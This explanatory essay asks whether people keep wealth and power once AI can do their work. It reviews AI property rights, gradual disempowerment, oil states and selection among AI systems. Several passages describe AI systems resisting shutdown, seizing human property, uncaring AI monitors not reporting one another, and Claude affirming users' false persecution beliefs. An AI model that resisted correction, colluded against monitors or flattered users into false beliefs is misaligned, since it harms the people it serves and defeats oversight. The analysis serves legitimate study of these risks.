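Being a million times richer helps with anything the economy can make more of. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that land and energy will become the key constraints in the long run, because investment cannot expand them. In the example above, all wealth grows about 1,900-fold in fifty years. If humanity's energy use grew as much from its current level of roughly 20 terawatts, it would reach nearly a third of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Well before then, owners would have to find growth that needs little energy, move industry into space, or fight over the available energy.

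Suppose people and AI systems each spend the same fraction of their wealth on renting land. They then divide the land in proportion to their wealth, so people rent 90 per cent of it at the start and 11 per cent after a century. By then, people's wealth has grown 1.2 million-fold, but the rent on an acre has grown 9.3 million-fold. If the population has not changed, each person has about an eighth of the space they had at the start.

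Electricity works the same way. An American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs around $5. If an AI company can earn $2 from each kilowatt-hour, it will pay almost that much, and the household's bill could rise to nearly $60 a day. The retired teacher would hardly notice the increase if her savings had grown as in the table, but on a pension fixed in dollars she couldn't afford to heat her home.

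Food depends on the same bidding. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would supply around 20 kilowatts on average, enough for perhaps fifteen of the leading AI chips of 2023 with their servers and cooling. There is still plenty of desert and poor soil for panels, so competition for cropland is mild. If it became intense, hungry people without money could not raise the price offered for crops.

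People who already own land are better off than tenants, because they don't face rising rents and could sell at a large profit. Property taxes might still force them out. If bidding raised the value of the teacher's house from $300,000 to $30 million, a 1 per cent tax would be $300,000 a year.

### Property for AI systems

One way to protect human property may be to let AI systems own things too. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this would make both sides safer. Under present law, an AI system belongs to a company, which will want to switch off or reprogram any system whose goals differ from its own. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike before it can. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Salib said that treating AI systems as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

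The situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 5 if both stay peaceful and 2 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 8 and leaves it with 0. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking (8 instead of 5 if the other is peaceful, 2 instead of 0 if it attacks), so both attack and end up with 2.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as corporations can. People could then give a system computing power in exchange for, say, a cancer cure, and courts could enforce each small bargain. If such trade is worth another 10 to each side over time, each side gets 15 from mutual peace and still only 8 from attacking a peaceful partner. Peace can then sustain itself, but the two sides need some initial trust because attacking remains the best reply to an attack. Threatening punishment does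 not help much, because a system that already expects to be switched off has little to lose. A grand peace treaty would not work either, since a breach might leave nobody able to sue.

Trade protects people less as AI systems become able to do without them, because the systems then gain less from it. If their gain falls from 10 to 2, peace is worth 7 to them and an attack is worth 8. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage may keep trade worthwhile for longer than many people expect. That may be true, but a very small gain from trade gives AI systems little reason not to seize something worth far more, such as land.

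Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, expects AI systems that own property to leave human owners alone, because a seizure would make everyone else's property less safe. His argument, in *The case for AI property rights*, does not depend on AI systems wanting anything from people. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, when they could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that people everywhere would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

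He cites the Bolsheviks' confiscations after the 1917 revolution. In an interview on episode 48 of AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, although civil war was also damaging the country.

In the same interview, the host Daniel Filan imagined an economy in which the best AI systems do 60 per cent of the work, older ones do 40 per cent, and people do none. If the best systems took people's property on the grounds that people were useless, the older ones could expect the same treatment once they became obsolete. Assadi thinks the older systems might refuse to work for their old wages, or destroy their own computers before anyone could take them. The best systems might then lose more than they gained from taking the property, and they too could fear being replaced by something better.

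Filan wondered whether the proposal amounted to a pause on AI, since companies would be unlikely to pay to build systems that kept their own wages. Assadi answered that companies would have to build systems that willingly gave the money back, which would make alignment profitable. Alternatively, the law could give each developer a partial stake in its AI. He guessed that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement was 5 to 10 per cent with property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

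### How the protection could fail

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one system can do everything alone, if AI systems coordinate so well that they do not need property rights, or if they settle on a rule that protects only AI owners. The last possibility deserves the most attention in a world of many AI systems. Russia's economy collapsed after the state took farms and factories from the people who ran them, but taking a retired teacher's shares would not disrupt production. The outcome depends on whether AI owners would see the seizure as a threat to all owners or only to human ones.

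Owners can also lose most of their property without losing all of it. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to give Native Americans ploughs and training in modern farming in return for most of their land. With modern farming, they might have needed only a tenth of their land. Assadi thinks the plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. Andrew Jackson later drove the Cherokee out, which Assadi considers irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. Even if AI systems followed Jefferson's example instead of Jackson's, people could lose nine-tenths of their land.

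Filan worried that one seizure might lead to others. If each of a hundred AIs independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something, the chance of at least one seizure would be 39 per cent. Other AI systems might punish the first offender, as Assadi hopes, or decide that the old rules no longer applied.

AI owners might be able to take people's property legally if they could change the rules. Assadi expects AI systems to control most property eventually, and large owners can usually pay for lobbyists and lawyers. A rule could exclude people without mentioning them. For example, it might let a company cancel the shares of any owner who failed to answer a notice within a second, or require every trustee to pass an examination no human could pass.

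People could also lose property through contracts they signed freely. A lender's agent might use the teacher's habits and fears to persuade her to mortgage her house on terms she did not understand, and a court would enforce them. Even if better-informed trading partners took only an extra 2 per cent of her wealth each year, after fifty years she would have 36 per cent of what she would otherwise have had. Her own agent could check the terms, provided it was as capable as the lender's and acted in her interest.

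*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a compromise called the A-corp, a company run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a digital certificate would show which company had authorised each action. If the law allowed AI systems to own things only through such companies, people would keep legal title to everything, though they might still lose control of the AI systems running the companies.

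### What happened to two groups of landowners

In 1887, Native American nations held about 138 million acres of land in the United States. By 1934 they held about 48 million, and most of the loss had happened through lawful procedures.

The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the president to divide reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government then opened the remaining "surplus" land to settlers, often after buying it cheaply. Tribes lost about 60 million acres this way. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land even if a treaty required the tribe's consent.

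Native families also lost most of the plots they received. The government was supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for owners they judged competent, and officials later gave full title to thousands of people who had not asked for it. These owners owed property tax, and many had little cash. Some sold to pay their debts, and others lost their land for unpaid taxes. By 1934 about 27 million acres, two-thirds of the land allotted to individuals, had passed out of Native ownership. In Oklahoma, where oil had made the Osage rich, courts appointed guardians to manage the money of supposedly incompetent owners, and many guardians stole from the owners.

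Landed families in Britain declined much more gently. The economist Thomas Piketty estimated that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of national capital in the early 1700s and less than 2 per cent three centuries later. The House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, and most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949. Yet the writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 per cent of England. The Grosvenor family acquired fields outside London by marriage in 1677. Those fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, so the family now has a fortune of around £10 billion.

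Not every noble family did so well. Erik Bengtsson and colleagues found that Swedish nobles held 29 per cent of private wealth in 1750, but that by 1900 a large minority of them were no richer than the average Swede. In Russia, the nobles lost all their land in the revolution.

British landowners lived under the same property law as the factory owners who overtook them, so a statute confiscating dukes' estates would have alarmed anyone who owned a mill or a mine. Native land, however, came under a separate body of law, and a settler in Nebraska had no reason to fear that Congress would declare his farm surplus. The American economy boomed during the allotment years. This is strong evidence against relying on Assadi's argument alone, because people do not fear being next if the law puts the victims in a different category.

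British landowners also helped write the rules for most of the transition, and they used legal settlements that stopped a reckless heir from selling the estate. Many Native Americans did not become citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades after. Allotment made their land easier to sell and tax when they had little power to object.

The newcomers also had different needs. Industrialists could grow rich without taking over a whole estate, and they paid landowners for coal and building plots, while settlers wanted the land itself. Human owners today look more like the British aristocrats, since they own nearly everything and make the laws. They would become more like the Native owners if they lost political power, fell under separate rules and held land that AI systems wanted for themselves.

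### Signs that ownership is becoming nominal

Shareholders can lose control of a company long before they lose their shares. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 per cent of the shares but a majority of the votes, so the other owners cannot remove him. They still receive dividends and can sell their shares. It would be more worrying if the owners of AI-run companies could not replace the managers or get a payout, even though the companies reported enormous profits every year.

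The quoted value of a portfolio could also become misleading. Readers can check how much electricity, farmland or living space a typical pension would buy each year. If pensions doubled in dollars but bought half as much land and power, their owners could afford less of what they most need. Readers can also check how much of the economy's growth comes from companies whose shares ordinary people can buy. If the most profitable new companies sold shares only to AI systems and a few insiders, even careful savers would fall behind.

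The allotment years are a reason to watch for laws that treat human owners as a special class. Such laws might look protective at first. A rule requiring people to let an approved AI guardian manage their savings could prevent many bad investments, but it would matter who chose the guardian and whether the owner could dismiss it. Court records would be another thing to check. If people almost never won cases against AI-run companies, or won but could not collect the money, their titles would be worth little even if the land registry preserved them carefully.

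## Will governments and culture serve people they do not need?

Company shares are worth something only while courts enforce their owners' claims, and state pensions are worth something only while governments keep paying them. If people can no longer earn a living from work, those with property and those without it will both depend on the state, which may by then no longer need them.

### Votes and usefulness

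*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working for them. *Explicit* control is what people do to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. *Implicit* alignment comes from the institution's reliance on people. A government that needs skilled workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers has reason to look after them even without elections.

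Suppose a city government collects $10 billion a year, $8 billion of it from taxes on wages, and spends $1 billion on schools. If closing the schools would eventually cut wages by a quarter, the government would lose $2 billion a year to save $1 billion, so even a mayor who didn't care about children would keep the schools open. Now suppose AI companies paid $9.5 billion of the $10 billion and wage taxes supplied the rest. Closing the schools would then save $1 billion a year and lose only $125 million, so only the voters or the mayor's conscience would keep them open.

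Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being useful protects people more than voting does, and that people underrate usefulness because nobody has seen a society without it. The same lack of experience also weakens their case, since nobody has seen how well votes alone would protect people.

### How one loss could lead to another

The argument starts with the economy. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and workers have long received about 60 per cent of income. Businesses mostly serve people because people earn money by working and then spend it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this loop. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will outpace one that waits for a manager to approve each decision. Students who expect AI to do legal work will stop training as lawyers, which will give law firms more reason to use AI. As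 wages shrink, more demand will come from AI companies and their owners, and the economy will produce more of what they want.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today. AI systems can write ideas, spread them and respond to them without human followers, so an idea could thrive even if it harmed all the people who believed it.

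Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023, is a small example of an idea spreading through machines. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because people's values determine how they vote and what they regulate. It claims that social media algorithms have shifted elections, but the evidence for this is mixed. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. Some saw posts in chronological order instead of an algorithm's selection. Over three months, this changed the content they saw quite a bit but hardly changed their political attitudes. The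 experiment could not measure the effect of years of conversation with a persuasive AI, which might be larger.

Governments depend on people for money, force and administration. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and automated police could replace officers who might refuse an order. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated forces would refuse only if someone had designed them to. Politicians might still pass laws while AI systems drafted, explained and carried them out, until no official understood enough to object.

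A loss of human influence in one of these domains can weaken it in the others. Richer AI companies can buy more lobbying and advertising, which can win them laws that make them richer still. Government support for everyone who has lost their wages can also backfire, because people who used to fund the state then depend on its payments, so they lose influence over the government and it gains power over them.

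The researcher Tom Davidson, in the discussion of his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why the three domains would not keep reinforcing one another in people's favour, since they start out in good order. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the links between the domains can spread harm as easily as benefits. That is true, but it means the links only amplify a decline that begins elsewhere. The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that institutions will neglect people once they can replace them.

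### Soldiers and the vote

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, made a historical case for this claim in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He argued that schooling and political rights made people more effective soldiers and workers, so countries that offered them could outdo rivals that did not. If so, democracy could be a brief adaptation to a time when states needed people.

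Britain in 1918 fits this account well. A new law nearly tripled the electorate, from about 8 million to 21 million. It let servicemen vote at 19 instead of 21, and took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909. Campaigners there had demanded "one man, one vote, one gun".

Other countries relied on soldiers without giving them much say in government. Prussia conscripted men of all classes from 1814, but until 1918 its voting system let the richest 5 per cent or so choose a third of the electors. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet in 1964 only about 7 per cent of eligible Black adults in Mississippi had managed to register to vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no war to fight.

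Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) compared possible causes of voting reform in two samples of countries, mostly European, between 1820 and 1938. They found strong evidence that governments extended the vote when revolutions nearby made them fear one at home, and weaker evidence that war led to reform. This supports part of Duvenaud's case, because it suggests that rulers gave up power under pressure, though the pressure came more from the trouble people could cause than from the work they did.

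People's usefulness to the state had a clearer effect on taxes. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012) studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. They found little evidence that extending the vote led to heavy taxes on the rich, but very strong evidence that mobilising a mass army did. Income taxes often followed the same pattern. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

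Mass armies have since largely disappeared, which gives a partial test of what happens when a state needs people less. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) traced the armies of 13 great powers over four centuries. Railways made mass armies practical, and precision weapons later made them less useful. The American armed forces shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.3 million today, and the top rate of income tax fell from 94 to 37 per cent. Taxes fell for many reasons, but their fall as the army shrank is at least consistent with Duvenaud's view. But the United States and Britain both ended conscription without taking the vote from anyone, and Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, has been one of the most stable democracies in Latin America.

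This suggests that political rights can outlive the reasons for granting them, but the evidence is modest because all these states still needed people as workers and taxpayers.

### States that live on oil

Oil states come closer to having a government that does not need its people's work. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from something like oil instead of from taxing what its people produce. Such a government can leave people untaxed and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

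Michael Ross (2001) found that among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance went with a drop of about half a point on a ten-point scale of democracy over five years. In his book *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil-producing countries were 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic governments.

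Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that comparing one country with another is misleading. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and might have been a monarchy even without it. They instead followed 168 countries over time, some back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such pattern, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy.

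Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect began only in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil, but governments nationalised the industry and began collecting the money themselves. When they analysed the later years of Haber and Menaldo's data separately, oil again appeared to hinder democracy. Anar Ahmadov (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, though it varied a good deal between regions. Ross concluded in a 2015 review that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than saying it destroys democracies.

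An experiment with nearly 2,000 people in Indonesia suggests one reason for this. Laura Paler (2013) led some participants to think of their local government's budget as money from their taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor how the government spent it. Giving people better information about the spending narrowed the difference.

Norway is the best-known exception. It found a large oil field in 1969, and its oil fund now holds roughly $2 trillion, more than $300,000 per resident. It has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norwegians had been voting for generations before the discovery, and the fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget. The state still needs people to work and pay taxes, so Norway is better evidence that strong institutions can manage a windfall than that they can survive when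 the state doesn't need its citizens.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI can do people's work, governments and companies will have as little reason to invest in people as the rulers of a badly run oil state. Woodhouse, in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, illustrates their argument with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose government sells mining rights to foreign companies and neglects schools and housing. Congo also suffered brutal colonial rule and two wars, so its minerals can explain only part of its poverty.

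Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide free schools and health care, and their citizens are well off by world standards, so *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to claim that most of them live in abject poverty. In Equatorial Guinea, however, the ruling family has grown rich on oil while much of the population has remained poor.

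Fear of revolt may explain some of the generosity of oil states toward their citizens. Oman had three modern schools in 1970, when a new sultan took power during an armed rebellion and began spending oil money on development. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on its citizens. An AI-run police force that could stop any uprising would remove this motive. A very rich state might still look after people, because doing so would cost it little.

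The comparison with oil states is therefore most worrying for people's say in government. The Gulf monarchies show that a government can keep citizens comfortable for decades while giving them little power. The comparison is less worrying for established democracies, because most of the evidence is about autocracies that survived. A state run by AI could still turn out worse than any oil state so far, because it might not need human soldiers, police and clerks, as even the Saudi monarchy does.

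The difference between the periods before and after nationalisation also matters for AI. If private companies keep most of the income from AI, the government will be less like a modern oil state and may depend mainly on those companies. Citizens would then have to worry about whether the companies' owners could control the government.

### Would everyone lose power?

Davidson accepts that governments may neglect citizens they do not need, but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems serve their users faithfully and earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, and their spending would determine which films, news and ideas were worth producing. Presidents and company heads could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal with each other. Davidson therefore expects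 power to concentrate in a small group. He guesses that a future in which AI alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but the retired teacher still loses her say if a few hundred people run the world. Human rulers would at least share her biology and perhaps some of her sympathies, which may improve her chances of being fed and housed.

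One of the paper's authors, replying beneath the post, questioned whether the people formally in charge would keep real power. The author pointed to the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no control over it. Government AI systems might serve the state as an institution, with officials merely approving the systems' recommendations. If the systems instead served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship.

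Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after defying Parliament. The example does show that a title can outlive the power behind it, but these kings saw the threat and fought it, which suggests that people at the top usually notice when they are losing control. If AI systems had to defeat such people by force, that would be closer to an ordinary takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

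The replies on culture are more persuasive. Davidson relies on rich people to pay for ideas that are good for them, but culture also shapes what they want. The author noted that Elon Musk's views are influenced by anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with hardly any money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing culture. That may not help if the owners want the largest audience. A company can make money from content that harms its readers, and its owners may read it too.

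Leaders might also give up control knowingly. In an example from another reply, a leader accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI system take over afterwards. If enough leaders did this, the others might have to do the same to keep up.

Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty frontier companies compete in several rival blocs. Users prefer assistants that flatter them, developers stop offering ones that tell unwelcome truths, and people adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely on such a scale. The scenario depends on AI systems that pursue their own aims to some extent but don't seek power. He doubts that this would last, because millions of AI researchers could work on correcting it.

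### Whether people would resist in time

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios of gradual decline treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that worsens the decline, but not feedback that slows or reverses it. Jedlička lists several mechanisms they omit. People act on their beliefs about AI, even mistaken ones, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Some would organise against AI, while others whose jobs depended on it would organise to defend it. Early choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights, can be hard to reverse. The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so AI will probably change them in different ways and at different speeds. People may also rebel simply because they feel that AI is limiting their freedom.

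He calls the possible result a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI causes an upheaval that redirects or halts its development. He does not claim to know when this might happen or who would win.

This is a good reason to doubt any scenario that ends the same way everywhere. But whether resistance succeeds depends a good deal on leverage. In 1812 the British government made breaking textile machines a capital crime and sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, who failed to get rid of the machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts.

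Duvenaud thinks resistance could speed up the loss of freedom. Today most people are too busy to block roads all day. He expects that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do, governments would restrict protest to keep functioning. He also expects governments to have less reason to let people move about freely once nobody has to go to work.

Duvenaud also expects citizens to become less tolerant of one another. Suppose a city of a million people shares a fixed $10 billion a year, or $10,000 each. If a group of 100,000 persuades the council to double its payments, each other resident loses about $1,100 a year. Each group then has a reason to silence the others. But he concedes that people could campaign together for a larger total, and in a fast-growing economy that might be easier than fighting over shares.

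He also claims that competition between countries would leave politicians little choice. This is less convincing for living standards than for political control. In a much larger economy, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take only a tiny share of output, and that share would rarely decide a war. Waiting for a human parliament to approve each military decision could be a much greater handicap.

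Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, so much of the work can wait. Voters still have real power in many countries, and they could use it to secure an income or limit automated policing before they lose their usefulness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it. People could depend on AI without losing all of those means.

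The order of events therefore matters. If jobs disappeared while police officers were still human and elections still changed governments, voters would have the motive and the means to act. But under the wage models, pay may keep rising until shortly before it collapses, so voters could feel prosperous while their governments automated the police and came to depend on taxes from AI companies. The token-tax paper argues for passing AI taxes early because governments may later have no incentive to pass them on citizens' behalf.

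AI could also help voters use their power better. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how citizens' AI agents could check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Paler's experiment gives this some support, since information made people more attentive even to money that did not come from their taxes. But being better informed gives voters more power only if the government will leave office when it loses an election.

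### What people hand over to an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a more personal loss of control, using AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

Under one definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, suppose somebody is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could wrongly convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill or taking advice does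 not count by itself.

A transcript rarely shows whether someone has acted against their values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for this. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as users regretting a message Claude had written for them.

| What could go wrong | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
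| Value judgements that are not the user's own | 0.01% to 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Some users described elaborate persecution by relatives or intelligence agencies, and Claude agreed that it was happening. Others sent romantic messages that Claude had written and later said the words had not felt like theirs. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

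In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their values gave much lower ones. The problematic patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possibility is that more vulnerable people started leaving ratings.

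The figures also cover only one company's assistant. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not see what users did afterwards, and many people who regretted something would never return to say so. The classifier usually came within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which is good enough to find patterns but not to measure rates precisely.

This study is only weak evidence about the loss of collective power, because someone who lets Claude write his love letters can still vote, strike and own shares. People could also lose all their influence without ever using a chatbot, if their government stopped needing them and ignored elections. Sharma and colleagues suggest that work could connect personal reliance on AI to the loss of collective power. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone and come to do most of the important work, while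 producing things that reflect human values less well.

AI assistants could affect governments more directly through elections. Suppose bad advice from assistants makes 50,000 of a million voters switch their votes. If they are equally likely to switch in either direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the winning margin typically moves by a few hundred votes. If they all use the same assistant and it pushes them the same way, the margin moves by 100,000. Competing assistants would reduce this danger only if they made different mistakes.

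## Will competition remove AI systems that spend resources on people?

An AI system that cared about the retired teacher might support her even if she had no wage, no savings and no vote that counted. Enough such systems could make up for the loss of all her other sources of support. But supporting her would leave them less money for growth, and a rival that ignored her could spend that money on more chips.

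### The selection argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that agents that spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship, could lose out to agents that do only what helps them multiply. He suggested that people may enjoy humour and music because they once served as hard-to-fake displays, which minds able to inspect one another directly would not need. The fittest way of life might then be endless drudgery. In another scenario, copied human minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised software, until the economy is booming but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom thought only a singleton could prevent this, for example by taxing agents that do nothing but multiply, and that it would have to act before those agents became strong.

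Alexander applied the same reasoning to competition of every kind. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700, but an owner who switches his off earns $999. If everyone copies him, they all earn nothing. Alexander argued that such pressures had not already ruined everything partly because of spare resources and physical limits. Even a cruel slave owner had to let his slaves sleep, for example, but AI weakens that limit because software does not tire.

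In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will act on AI systems. Selection needs only variation, some inheritance from one generation to the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, whether or not they want to reproduce. Companies and armies under pressure will adopt whichever systems help them win, so a system that quietly breaks a rule to get results may spread further than one that refuses. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems over those that put people first.

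### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Suppose AI systems turn everything they have into new resources in each round of growth. A caring variant gives 5 per cent of the result to people and reinvests 95 per cent. An uncaring variant reinvests all of it and starts with 1 per cent of the population.

| Round | Share of uncaring systems |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 60 | 18% |
| 90 | 50% |
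| 120 | 83% |
| 150 | 96% |

The uncaring variant gains only about 5 per cent on its rival in each round, but the gains compound. The caring systems keep their majority for most of a century if a round takes a year, but lose it in less than two years if a round takes a week.

The result also depends heavily on how much the caring variant gives away. If it gives away 1 per cent instead of 5, the uncaring variant needs about 460 rounds to reach half. If it gives away 0.1 per cent, the uncaring variant needs about 4,600. An economy large enough to support everyone on a tiny share of its output would therefore greatly slow this kind of selection. Something else, such as a fashion for a different design, might easily matter more.

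The caring systems may also keep growing while they lose their majority. If resources grow by 20 per cent a round before any gifts, the caring systems still grow by 14 per cent and give people more each round. People lose out only if the uncaring systems outbid them for land and energy, attack them, or change the rules. The example also leaves out any benefit a system gets from caring. A caring system that attracted 6 per cent more business would outgrow its rival.

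### How large a penalty has to be

Mohseni works out what it would take to stop an uncaring variant from spreading. It gains the share that caring variants give to people, but it risks a penalty. So it spreads only if

chance of detection × resources lost when detected < share that caring variants give away.

If caring systems spend 5 per cent of their resources on people, monitors catch half of the uncaring ones, and each one caught loses 20 per cent of its resources, the expected penalty is 10 per cent. That is twice what an uncaring system saves by ignoring people, so uncaring systems die out. The penalty could be a fine, but the developer might instead retire the model, or its customers might leave.

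The protection is weaker if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because uncaring monitors may not report one another. In Mohseni's version, detection falls in proportion to the share of systems that still care. Once half are uncaring, monitors catch only a quarter of offenders and the expected penalty drops to 5 per cent. Beyond that point the uncaring variant saves more than it loses, so it takes over. With a penalty of 12 per cent instead of 20, the tipping point comes when 17 per cent of systems are uncaring, so a population in which five out of six systems still care can look safe but be close to collapse.

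Even if all AI systems care about people, each may leave the others to pay for helping them. If two AI companies both want the teacher to have heating and one pays her bill, the other gets what it wants for free and can reinvest the money it saved. Mohseni shows that if resources go to whoever keeps the most, one devoted system cannot make up for others that care too little, because it would shrink as it paid for everyone.

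### A model in which helping people pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT ask whether selection could favour helpful AI without anyone punishing unhelpful systems. They start from the fact that copies of one model can all fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If people first repair the systems that have helped them, helping people works as insurance against such failures.

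In the model, a *lineage* is a family of AI copies that share a policy, such as a particular training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, every copy either spends a fraction of its resources on a service to people or uses them all to make more copies. The policy sets how often copies do each. In most generations, the copies that serve people multiply more slowly. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage, and then a copy has successors only if somebody restores it.

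Suppose helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, a failure happens in one cycle out of twenty, and people restore every helpful copy and no others. A copy that helps nobody doubles in a normal cycle.

| Copies that help people | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a failure | Average growth per cycle in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | × 2.00 | × 0 | Dies out |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | × 1.71 |
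| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.5 | × 1.78 |
| All | × 1.80 | × 1.0 | × 1.75 |

The fastest-growing lineage is the one in which half of the copies help. A lineage that helps nobody leads until the first failure and then disappears. Because growth compounds, avoiding a heavy loss can be worth a smaller gain in every ordinary cycle. If copies of the same lineage always acted alike, this mixture would be impossible, and the best policy would generally be for every copy to help or for none to.

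People have to favour the AI systems that help them, not just be useful to AI in general. Suppose one lineage keeps a hospital running, and the healthier technicians then repair every lineage equally well. Selection removes the lineage that ran the hospital, because it spent resources that its rivals didn't. In the example, people must make the right choice, restoring a helpful copy or refusing an unhelpful one, more than 74 per cent of the time. If failures come only once in fifty cycles, the threshold rises to 86 per cent, because the prospect of being restored is worth less when failures are rare.

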